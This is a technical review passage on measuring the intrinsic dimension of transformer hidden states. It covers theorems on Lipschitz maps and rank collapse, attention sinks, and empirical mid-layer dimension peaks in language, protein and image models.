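A layer can raise the dimension of the last-token cloud even if it is Lipschitz as a map on whole texts. Suppose every text has two tokens. The first token's vector can lie anywhere in a two-dimensional region, and the second token's vector is always the same. The last-token cloud is then a single point, with dimension 0. If attention replaces the second vector with the average of the two, the last-token cloud becomes two-dimensional, while the whole-text cloud stays two-dimensional. The theorem bounds the last-token cloud's dimension only by the dimension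 of all the tokens' states taken together, and that bound is far too high to rule out the observed rises.

BERT's first-token vector is identical for every text before the first layer, so the set of these vectors has dimension 0. Any variation after that comes from other tokens. Similarly, the average of the token vectors after a layer is not determined by their average before it.

Schulte and Rügamer used the last tokens of 10,000 prompts for their language-model experiments, so the rises in estimated dimension they found do not contradict their theorem. Their case is much stronger for the image networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. These networks pass the entire representation of an image from layer to layer, so the theorem applies in full, but the estimates still rise, even within a single class of images.

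The theorem applies to within-prompt clouds in BERT but not in autoregressive models. In BERT, a token's update depends on its own vector and on the set of all the vectors in the text. That set is the same for every token, so one function updates the whole cloud. In an autoregressive model, each token attends to a different set of earlier tokens, so no single function updates the whole cloud and the dimension can rise. The theorem also doesn't apply to models that feed token positions directly into attention, as ModernBERT does.

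### Dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer also show, with no assumption about the layers, that a model's hidden states have dimension zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts and therefore only countably many hidden states, and any countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero. Each hidden state that can occur has a fixed probability $c > 0$, so a ball of radius $r$ around it has probability at least $c$ however small $r$ is, and $\log c / \log r$ goes to zero as $r$ shrinks.

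They exempt images because blending smoothly between two images makes sense, and they treat the discreteness of pixel values as a side effect of storage.

The proof is correct, but it also makes the Lipschitz theorem uninformative for language models, because if every layer has dimension zero, the dimension cannot change between layers. The theorem is informative only if the hidden states are treated as an approximation to a continuous distribution, which already means ignoring the smallest scales.

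Those scales can reasonably be ignored. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. If that many points formed a regular grid in a 40-dimensional cube, the spacing would be about 1/200 of the cube's side length. Even if only $10^{30}$ of the texts were plausible, the spacing would be less than a fifth of the side length. Neighbours in a sample of 10,000 points are much farther apart than that, so no estimator would detect that the set is discrete.

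### What the estimates could be measuring instead

The estimates can be defended because they describe a sample at a finite scale, where a Lipschitz map can raise the dimension. For example, a thousand points from a cloud with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in eighteen others look two-dimensional. A layer that stretches the eighteen thin directions a thousandfold is Lipschitz, with $L = 1{,}000$, and makes the sample look many-dimensional, although the true dimension is 20 before and after. The rise in the estimate still reflects a real change, because the layer has enlarged differences that were previously too small to matter.

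Schulte and Rügamer prove that TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator target the pointwise dimension, but the proof requires neighbouring points to become arbitrarily close. In 40 dimensions, no realistic sample comes near that limit. They also propose, as a minimum requirement for any future estimator, that its estimates never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This would rule out correct estimators for last-token clouds, whose dimension can rise from layer to layer.

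They suggest that the estimates depend on how evenly variance is spread across linear directions. In all three language models, the distances between last-token vectors grew with depth. In the early layers, the distance to the nearest neighbour grew by about as much as the distance to the 64th, which pushes the ratios between neighbour distances towards 1 and raises the estimates. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little. Average cosine similarity barely changed with depth, so it could not explain the pattern.

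They also point to the growing length of the vectors, but length alone cannot be the cause, because doubling every vector leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The estimate rises if a layer adds new variation in many directions, which adds a similar amount to every squared distance. For example, if the median squared distances to the first and second neighbours are 1 and 1.1, the median rule for TwoNN gives about 15 dimensions. Adding 1 to both gives about 28.

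The matrix entropy of the centred hidden states rose and fell with depth much as the GRIDE estimates did, and the match also held in image networks. This resemblance, seen in a modest number of models, suggests but does not establish that variance spread drives the estimates. Hadfield's argument that TwoNN approximates the participation ratio in sparse Gaussian samples is an independent reason to expect the link. If variance spread does drive the estimates, a mid-layer peak reflects the spread of the data, and researchers can still use the curves without claiming that they count the coordinates of a surface.

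The closest thing to a published reply is *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026). Baroni and Macocco also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues that reported a mid-layer peak. The new paper cites Schulte and Rügamer's criticism without discussing the theorem, but its experiments are directly relevant to the question of scale.

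One experiment used sets of 10,000 prompts that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. It ran GRIDE, which estimates dimension from each point's distances to its neighbours of rank $k/2$ and $k$, on the last-token vectors of Qwen3-8B at six values of $k$. If each noun ends more than $k$ prompts, the neighbours are mostly prompts with the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. If each noun ends at most $k/2$ prompts, both neighbours must come from other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The switch between these cases is predicted to begin at $10{,}000/k$ nouns, or about 78 nouns at $k = 128$. As nouns were added, the estimate fell until the switch and then rose. The switch came at the predicted point in seven other models too.

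The effect can reverse a comparison between word types. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but prepositions had the higher estimate when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 prompts per word.

The central peak was fairly stable across scales and datasets, which suggests that it does not come from one choice of $k$. A second, sharper peak appeared in late layers, but only near the switch, and Osman and colleagues attributed it to the estimator changing from one kind of neighbour to the other. The set with a single noun clearly shows why the Lipschitz theorem does not cover last-token clouds. All 10,000 last-token vectors in this set are identical before the first layer, so all their later variation comes from the context.

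### A lemma about joining two directions

Kowsher and colleagues wanted to explain why bidirectional models do better on language-understanding tasks. They represent a one-way model by a vector $Z^{\rightarrow}$ of length $D$, computed from the text so far. They represent a bidirectional model by a vector of length $2D$ that concatenates $Z^{\rightarrow}$ with a backward vector $Z^{\leftarrow}$, computed from the text that follows. Their lemma is that the concatenated vector has at least as high a participation ratio as $Z^{\rightarrow}$ alone, provided that the matrix of covariances between the two halves is invertible.

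The lemma is false. Kowsher and colleagues correctly note that adding $Z^{\leftarrow}$ increases both the numerator of the ratio (the square of the total variance) and its denominator (the sum of squared eigenvalues). They conclude from this that the ratio increases, but a ratio can fall when its numerator and denominator both grow.

Suppose $Z^{\rightarrow}$ has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so its participation ratio is 2. Let $Z^{\leftarrow}$ have variances 100 and 1, and let each coordinate have a covariance of 0.1 with its counterpart in the other half. The joint covariance matrix is

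$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix of covariances between the halves is 0.1 times the identity, which is invertible, so the lemma's condition holds. The total variance is 103, and the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, 10,003.04. The joint participation ratio is therefore 103²/10,003.04, or about 1.06, down from 2. The effective rank also falls, from 2 to about 1.18, so the lemma fails in its general form as well.

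A weaker statement is true. Let $T$ be the total variance of each half, $S$ its sum of squared eigenvalues, and $\lVert C \rVert^2$ the sum of the squared covariances between the halves, which is never more than $\sqrt{S_{\rightarrow} S_{\leftarrow}}$. Then

$$\text{PR}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{(T_{\rightarrow} + T_{\leftarrow})^2}{S_{\rightarrow} + S_{\leftarrow} + 2\lVert C \rVert^2} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{T_{\rightarrow} + T_{\leftarrow}}{\sqrt{S_{\rightarrow}} + \sqrt{S_{\leftarrow}}}\right)^2$$

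The fraction on the right lies between $T_{\rightarrow}/\sqrt{S_{\rightarrow}}$ and $T_{\leftarrow}/\sqrt{S_{\leftarrow}}$, the square roots of the two halves' participation ratios. The joint ratio is therefore at least the smaller of the halves' ratios, so the lemma holds whenever the backward half's ratio is at least as high as the forward half's. If the halves have the same spectrum, joining them multiplies the ratio by between 1 and 2, and by exactly 2 if they are uncorrelated. Two similar networks that read the same text in opposite directions would probably come close to this.

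Even if the lemma were correct, it would have little bearing on BERT, which mixes both sides of the text in each hidden state at every layer rather than joining two one-way models, as the slightly earlier ELMo did. No part of a BERT hidden state matches the hidden state of a GPT model. Kowsher and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point, since another theorem in the same appendix gives one-way and bidirectional representations the same length. The lemma therefore cannot be used to determine whether BERT or GPT-2, both with an ambient dimension of 768, has the higher effective dimension. The values that Kowsher and colleagues measured in trained models do not depend on the lemma and need separate assessment.

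Their theorem about mutual information is sound for joined vectors. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the text $X$. Learning $Z^{\leftarrow}$ as well as $Z^{\rightarrow}$ cannot increase the remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(X; Z^{\rightarrow}, Z^{\leftarrow}) \ge I(X; Z^{\rightarrow})$$

The same holds for information about a task's correct answer. The participation ratio has no such guarantee because it depends on scale. Multiplying one coordinate by a hundred leaves the mutual information unchanged but can bring the participation ratio close to 1.

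The inequality also allows its two sides to be equal, so it is weaker than Kowsher and colleagues' summary that bidirectional representations retain "strictly more" information. The two sides are equal if no two texts produce the same sequence of forward states, because those states then determine the text.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

Attention works by weighted averaging, and repeated averaging tends to pull the tokens' vectors together. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network that has only attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward parts. Let $R_\ell$ be the distance, after layer $\ell$, between the table of a text's hidden states and the nearest table whose rows are all identical. After $L$ layers,

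$$R_L \le \left(\frac{4 \beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{(3^L - 1)/2} R_0^{\,3^L}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads (attention operations that run side by side in a layer), $d_{qk}$ is the length of the vectors that attention compares, and $\beta$ limits the size of the weights. If the bracket equals 1 and $R_0$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer and $10^{-9}$ after two. The collapse accelerates because as the vectors become more alike, so do the tokens' attention weights, which makes the averages more alike too. The formula guarantees collapse only for small weights, but Dong and colleagues observed it much more widely in experiments.

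Residual connections can prevent this collapse. They make the output a sum over paths that pass through some layers and skip others, and the path that skips every layer carries the input through unchanged. Dong and colleagues showed that for infinitely many choices of weights, $R$ never falls below its starting value at any depth. This guarantee is weak because their example switches attention off, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem. Feed-forward layers slow the collapse because their Lipschitz constant multiplies the bracket in the bound.

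These theorems limit the size of the cloud but not its effective dimension. If a cloud shrinks a thousandfold in every direction, its centred participation ratio and TwoNN estimate stay the same. Its uncentred participation ratio falls towards 1, because the vector shared by all the tokens increasingly dominates the spectrum. The theorems also concern the cloud of tokens within a single prompt. The tokens of each text can collapse to one point while the points for different texts stay far apart, so the dimension across prompts can remain high.

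### Masks and normalisation

The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to other masks. Without residual connections or normalisation, the tokens collapse to a common vector whenever at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through several layers, as the first token can in an autoregressive model. After $t$ layers, the distance from collapse is at most a constant times $(1 - \epsilon^r)^{t/r}$, where $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weights that the mask allows and $r$ is the number of layers the influence needs to reach every token. Since $r$ is 1 for both full and causal attention, this bound does not distinguish BERT from GPT. Sliding-window attention has a larger $r$, so its bound shrinks more slowly with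 depth.

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role, because they could absorb it into the weight matrices. Wu and colleagues disagreed, because normalisation rescales each token's vector separately, which a weight matrix shared by all tokens cannot do. They gave an example with two tokens in two dimensions under a causal mask. The first token settles at the top or bottom of the unit circle. For a range of starting positions, the second settles at a different point that is not opposite the first, so the pair keeps rank 2. More generally, they proved that for some choices of weights, attention with normalisation has resting states of every rank from one to full.

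Tokens can collapse to one point even with normalisation. This happens under full attention if the value matrices, which transform the vectors before attention averages them, only rotate or reflect. It also happens under causal attention if, in addition, no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart.

In this setting, Wu and colleagues' upper bound shrinks by a factor of $1 - n\epsilon^2$ every two layers, where $n$ is the number of tokens that can influence all the others. Every token can do this under full attention, but only the first can under causal attention, so they suggest that causal masks slow the collapse. The evidence for this is thin, because an upper bound that shrinks more slowly does not prove a slower collapse. The bounds are also very loose at realistic depths. With 50 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.01$, they fall by about 8% over 32 layers for full attention and 0.2% for causal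 attention.

*RankFormer* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, makes a different case for causal attention. Each token gives itself a positive weight and later tokens zero weight, so the attention matrix is triangular with a positive diagonal. It is therefore invertible, and multiplying by it preserves rank, whereas multiplying by a full attention matrix can reduce rank. This is true but probably makes little practical difference, because full attention matrices are singular only in special cases, such as when two tokens have identical weights. Invertible matrices can also shrink some directions almost to zero. If each of 100 tokens averages evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the causal attention matrix has a determinant of about $10^{-158}$. The collapse that Wu and colleagues proved for causal masks happens even though every layer preserves the exact rank.

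### Clusters when the residual connection is present

Newer proofs include the residual connection and normalisation but leave out the feed-forward parts. They treat depth as continuous time and tokens as particles moving on a sphere. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proved that if the value matrix is the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position, for almost any starting positions and any query and key matrices. The corresponding proofs for full attention need much stronger assumptions. Causal attention is easier to analyse because each token depends only on earlier ones, but this does not mean that the two behave differently. Karagodin and colleagues expect the value matrix to determine the end state in both cases.

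They conjectured that if the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues, the tokens gather at two opposite points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, proved a version of this for symmetric value matrices, with further conditions on the query and key matrices. They say these conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models. The conjectured clustering fails in general when the largest eigenvalue is negative. Tokens then repel each other, and Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads with negative largest eigenvalues in a trained model.

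| Result | Parts included | Mask | As depth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | attention only | full | tokens become identical, doubly exponentially fast |
| Wu and colleagues | attention only | full, causal or sliding window | tokens become identical, exponentially fast |
| Wu and colleagues | attention, normalisation; rotating value matrices | full; causal for some inputs | tokens become identical |
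| Wu and colleagues | attention, normalisation; specially chosen weights | causal | any rank can persist |
| Karagodin and colleagues | attention, normalisation, residual; identity value matrix | causal | one cluster |
| Nguyen and colleagues | attention, normalisation, residual; symmetric value matrices | causal | two opposite clusters |

Two opposite clusters lie on a line, so their centred participation ratio is 1. Taken literally, the theory predicts that within-prompt dimension falls to 1 or 0 in a deep enough network. Real networks are probably not deep enough. In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens on a circle formed seven clusters, which barely moved for a long time before they began to merge. One simulation by Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 layers with shared weights, whereas BERT-base has 12 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. The intermediate clusters are therefore more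 relevant to real models than the end state, and a cloud of $m$ tight clusters can have up to $m-1$ dimensions.

### Why trained models do not collapse

Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through BERT, GPT-2 and two other trained models. The hidden states kept full rank at every layer in all four, although the tokens gradually concentrated in a narrow range of directions. This rules out exact collapse in both kinds of model, but rank counts every direction with any variance, so the participation ratio could still be small.

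Training may itself produce a defence against mixing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of the attention despite having little meaning. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. In a head that they examined in Gemma 7B, this marker's value vector was very small, so attending to it left the other tokens almost unchanged. (Sinks also go together with massive activations, which distort linear measures in their own way.)

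Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks slow mixing by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens in Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They also distinguish rank collapse, which comes with depth, from representational collapse, in which the last two tokens of a text become hard to tell apart as the text gets longer. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the reverse. Autoregressive models therefore face a problem with long texts that depth alone does not capture. Barbero and colleagues also found stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Sinks are not unique to autoregressive models, since earlier researchers had seen similar do-nothing attention patterns in BERT.

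## Measurements in autoregressive models

Trained autoregressive models show little sign of the full collapse that the theorems predict for pure attention. When they process ordinary text, the intrinsic dimension of their hidden states usually rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle of the network and declines towards the output. The position and height of the peak vary between models, but the height varies even more with the choice of hidden states to include in the point cloud. Two studies from 2026 found no mid-layer peak, and both used text that the models had generated themselves.

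### Proteins and images

Researchers described this profile in other kinds of data before studying it closely in language models. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) examined two families of transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. ESM-2 learns to fill in masked amino acids in protein sequences, so it is bidirectional. Image GPT (iGPT) treats an image as a sequence of coloured pixels and learns to predict the next pixel. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each sequence and ran TwoNN on the averages for 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images.

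In ESM-2, the dimension peaked within the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for many layers and rose back towards its starting value at the end. In iGPT, the peak was about 25, 28 and 32 in models with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The dimension then fell only to about 22, and the two larger models had a second, shallower peak near the output.

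Valeriani and colleagues attribute the rise in dimension in ESM-2's last layers to its masked training task, because those layers have to recover the missing tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because iGPT predicts the next token and its output dimension was also close to its input dimension. The two model families also differ in their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training task.

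The layers around the peak rearrange the data most. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, a protein kept about half of its nearest neighbours from one layer to the next, while in the flat stretch of the larger models it kept more than 90%. Snapshots of the 650-million-parameter model show that the peak formed early in training and that the later layers dropped to their low dimension afterwards, between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

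### Five language models on ordinary text

Cheng and colleagues measured five autoregressive models of similar size: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OPT-6.7B and OLMo-7B. All have 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. Each point cloud contained the last-token vectors of 10,000 short sequences from BookCorpus, the Pile or WikiText. For each model and corpus, they ran GRIDE at increasing values of $k$, looked for a plateau in the estimates and used one $k$ for all layers, usually around 32.

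All five models had a peak. In four of them, it began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues mark the end of a peak where the decline is steepest, and its start where the curve was at the same height on the way up. For a given model, the peak started at nearly the same layer on all three collections, but it was lower on BookCorpus. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its lower-cased novels are the least similar to the models' training data. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the curves.

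Model size affected the height of the peak more than the shape of the profile. The peak grew with size across versions of Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which have ambient dimensions of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120. Most of the growth came between the two smaller models, so the effective dimension did not simply scale with the ambient dimension.

In every model, the estimated dimension also rose a second time near the output, but it reached the height of the main peak only in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse this second rise. It may come from the switch between kinds of neighbour that Osman and colleagues found in their noun experiment. At $k=32$, the 32nd and 64th neighbours can both share a point's last word only if at least 65 of the 10,000 sequences end in that word. A word as common as "the" meets this condition, but most words don't, so an estimate from ordinary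 text mixes comparisons between sequences with the same last word and comparisons between sequences with different last words.

### Scrambled text and untrained models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the peak depends on the text making sense by shuffling all the tokens in each collection and cutting new sequences from the result. Shuffling preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the dimension fell in the middle layers, leaving it low throughout the network, so word frequencies alone do not produce the peak.

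The ordinary and scrambled clouds were measured with different values of $k$ in 12 of the 15 pairings of model and collection, which may be a weakness. For Llama on BookCorpus, for example, $k$ was 32 for ordinary text and 128 for scrambled text. This difference in scale probably didn't cause the drop in dimension, because the drop also occurred for OPT and Pythia on BookCorpus, where the two values matched. A harder problem is that scrambled text is unlike anything the models trained on, so the low dimension may reflect unfamiliar input in general as well as missing meaning.

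Untrained models had no peak even on ordinary text, so the architecture alone does not create one. In Pythia's training snapshots, the dimension grew at every layer between step 512 and the final step, 143,000, and the profile became more sharply peaked. On two of the three collections, the estimates used $k=4$ at step 512 and 32 or 64 later, so the earliest curve is harder to compare with the rest. The estimates on the third, BookCorpus, used $k=32$ at every snapshot.

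### Shared neighbours across layers and models

A peak in dimension doesn't reveal what the layer represents. To find out whether two layers arrange the same texts in a similar way, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_i$$

For each text $i$, the method finds its nearest neighbour in representation $A$. The rank $r^B_i$ is that neighbour's position when the other texts are ordered by their distance from $i$ in $B$. If the nearest neighbour in $A$ is always the nearest in $B$, every rank is 1 and $\Delta$ is close to 0. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. The measure is asymmetric, because $A$ may predict the neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ predicts those in $A$.

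In Llama, OPT and Pythia, the imbalance from a layer to the first layer was highest around the dimension peak, so texts that were close together at the peak had been far apart in the first layer. In the first layer, the last token's vector still mostly reflects the token itself, so the peak layers probably no longer group texts by their last word. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer could predict with $\Delta$ at or below 0.1. This count dipped at the peak, so the arrangement of texts there did not last long.

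They then compared the layers of different models. Low values of $\Delta$ concentrated where the peaks of two models intersected, so separately trained models placed similar texts close together in their high-dimensional layers. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in other models better than those models predicted theirs. Between Pythia and OPT, $\Delta$ was small and nearly the same in both directions.

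This is good evidence that the models learn something in common, but similarity doesn't require high dimension, since low information imbalance also occurred outside the peaks. The results also depend on the similarity measure. Linear CKA, a standard similarity score for two sets of vectors, broadly agreed with the information imbalance, but neighbourhood overlap and representational similarity analysis gave no interpretable pattern.

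### Multiple-choice questions

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers 28 open models, including models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Pythia, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Its main experiments use multiple-choice questions about grammar, news topics, film reviews, academic subjects, and cause and effect. Each point in the cloud represents the last token of one prompt, from which the model predicts the answer's letter.

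The effective dimensionality of the feed-forward updates rose, peaked mid-network and then fell, while that of the hidden states changed more smoothly and often in one direction. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found peaks in the hidden states. The question format may partly explain the difference. Prompts built from one template usually end in the same token, so their last-token vectors start out identical. The final layers then only need to separate a few answer letters, whereas ordinary text can continue with any word.

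The hump appeared only when a model's accuracy rose well above the baseline, which is consistent with the scrambled-text result. It was sharp on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and flatter on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In larger models, the dimension tended to peak earlier and to be lower in the last layer.

To find the layer at which the models arrived at an answer, the study also applied each model's output matrix to the hidden states of every layer and checked whether the resulting prediction was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy tended to jump just after the peak in dimension. In Pythia models solving simple arithmetic, however, accuracy began to rise where the dimension reached a low point. A peak therefore does not reliably mark the layer where a model arrives at an answer, and the paper describes the link as a correlation.

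Adding worked examples to the prompts lowered the last-layer dimension, especially in the feed-forward updates. In an arithmetic test with up to 50 examples, this held for most Pythia sizes but not for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The paper interprets the drop as more efficient compression. If all the prompts opened with the same examples, a simpler explanation would be that they shared more context.

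### Tokens pooled from many texts

A researcher can also pool the tokens of many texts into a single cloud. This pooled token cloud includes every position in a text, unlike a last-token cloud, and mixes subjects and styles, unlike a within-prompt cloud. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* pools about 1,800 tokens per layer from random WikiText passages.

| Model | Layers | Ambient dimension | TwoNN peak | Levina-Bickel peak | Levina-Bickel, last layer |
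|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak came at roughly 40 to 60% of the depth, for example at layer 20 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 13 of 24 in OPT-1.3B. By the last layer, the Levina-Bickel estimate had fallen to between half and two thirds of its peak. (The paper calls this profile an "hourglass", which is confusing, since an hourglass is narrow in the middle.)

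The paper concludes that the peak is nearly the same whatever the ambient dimension. The TwoNN column supports this, but the Levina-Bickel column is less clear, because the larger model's peak is 10 to 17% higher than the smaller one's in each family. Growth is also hard to detect with this sample. For 20 dimensions and 1,800 points, TwoNN has a random error of about 0.5, and the larger models' TwoNN peaks are only 0.4 to 1.4 higher than the smaller models'. The estimators' bias at high dimensions would also make any real growth look smaller. The table does show that the estimated peak grows far more slowly than the ambient dimension, which more than doubles in every family.

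The most detailed published profiles come from mixture-of-experts models. In these models, most layers replace the feed-forward part with many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters and ambient dimensions of 1,024 and 1,280. At every layer, they ran TwoNN with the usual trimming on 5,000 tokens, chosen at random from 20,000 tokens of held-out text. They also measured a separate series of snapshots from the training of an 8-billion-parameter model.

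| Depth | 3.4B, final | 8B, final | 8B series, step 2,000 | 8B series, step 4,000 | 8B series, step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 13.4 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Last layer | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Highest value | 14.1 (layer 7 of 12) | 15.0 (layer 9 of 16) | 13.0 (layer 11) | 14.3 (layer 10) | 12.8 (layer 10) |

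The two final models have very similar profiles when plotted against relative depth. The peak was already present at step 2,000, and its height rose until step 4,000 and then fell. Between step 4,000 and step 20,000, the dimension increased in the first seven layers and decreased in the last nine, whereas Cheng and colleagues saw it grow at every layer in Pythia. Their clouds were made of last tokens, while these were made of pooled tokens. The architectures and the length of training also differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

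The peak in the final 8-billion-parameter model is also 2.2 higher than at the end of the separate series, a larger gap than the 0.9 between the two model sizes. Small differences in peak height are therefore weak evidence for an effect of model size. Wang and colleagues rely only on the order of the layers. They gave larger experts to the deeper, higher-dimensional layers, which lowered prediction error on held-out text.

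The estimate before the first layer, about 0.2, is meaningless because of duplicate vectors, and Wang and colleagues exclude it. Vectors of the same token are probably still bunched together in the first layer or two, which may distort those estimates too, so the steepness of the early rise is less certain than the rise itself.

### Tokens within one text

Viswanathan and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, all of which Cheng and colleagues also studied, so a difference in models can't explain why the within-prompt dimensions are about four times lower than the last-token ones. The within-prompt profile still peaks in the early to middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues used GRIDE with each token's second and fourth neighbours, because the text supplies only 1,024 points and their density is roughly even only out to about 20 neighbours. Two other neighbour-based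 estimators gave similar profiles.

For one scientific text in Llama, they also varied the degree of scrambling by cutting the text into equal blocks of tokens and shuffling them, with smaller blocks giving stronger scrambling. To calibrate the method, they scrambled 50 texts in the same way and compared them with the originals using BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. The average score was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of 4 and 0.03 with single tokens. The dimension peak grew with stronger scrambling, so the effect also occurs when the text is only partly scrambled.

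The within-prompt dimension also rises with surprisal, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. This fits the scrambling result. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the output layer, a linear map that turns the final hidden states into scores for the next token. The uncertainty of the prediction grows with the effective dimension of those scores.

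This explanation works for the last layer, but the correlation already appears in early layers, well before the model computes its prediction. A property of the text itself may be involved. For example, a text with a varied vocabulary is probably harder to predict, and its representations are probably more spread out from the first layers on.

A linear classifier given only the effective dimension at each layer separated malicious from benign prompts with 90 to 95% accuracy and beat the safety filters Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the same data. It isn't clear how much of this accuracy comes from detecting harmful intent and how much from detecting the unusual wording of many attacks.

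### Reasoning that the model generates

Recent studies have also measured dimension as models write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave MMLU questions to models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, which generated answers of up to 15,000 tokens. At each step, they recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer, and they treated the states from one answer as a cloud of points. They estimated dimension with the tight local estimator (TLE), which uses the distances from each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and the distances among those neighbours. The estimated dimension fell quickly with depth and often ended below 10.

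Because of the causal mask, the states that Ma and colleagues collected step by step are the same as a within-prompt cloud of the generated text, but their estimated dimension does not peak in the middle layers. The estimator probably does not explain this, since Viswanathan and colleagues also tried TLE with 20 neighbours and found a peak. The remaining possible causes are the text, the models and the length of the answers, which Ma and colleagues did not fix in their main analysis. A model's own output is usually easier for it to predict than human writing, which could explain the low estimates but not the missing peak.

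One of Ma and colleagues' controls can't work as intended. They shuffled the order of the tokens in each recorded trajectory, recomputed the dimension and reported that the compact structure did not reappear. But their estimator uses only the distances between points, so the dimension should have stayed exactly the same unless they shuffled the text and ran it through the model again. Their other controls, which used weakly structured prompts and shortened answers, do not have this problem.

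Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, pooled the last-token states from many generation steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Using a Levina-Bickel estimator with the harmonic mean, they found that the dimension dipped in the middle layers, the reverse of the usual profile. Their main case was Qwen3, but Osman and colleagues found a central peak in Qwen3-8B using the last tokens of written prompts, so the model family alone does not explain the dip.

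Zhang and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign of abstraction. In a separate test, they gave the model sequences that followed the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". In the middle layers, the representations of matching patterns became more alike, and a classifier trained on one vocabulary could identify the patterns in the other, while individual words became harder to recover. Their evidence linking the dip to abstraction is indirect, because they measured dimension on mathematics problems and abstraction on artificial sequences. Cheng and colleagues also place abstract processing in the middle layers, but they found high dimension there. A layer's dimension is therefore a poor guide to whether it represents abstract information.

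### What recurs and what varies

| Study | Points in one cloud | Text | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | last tokens of 10,000 sequences | books, web text, encyclopedia | peak, about layers 7 to 20 of 32; later in OPT |
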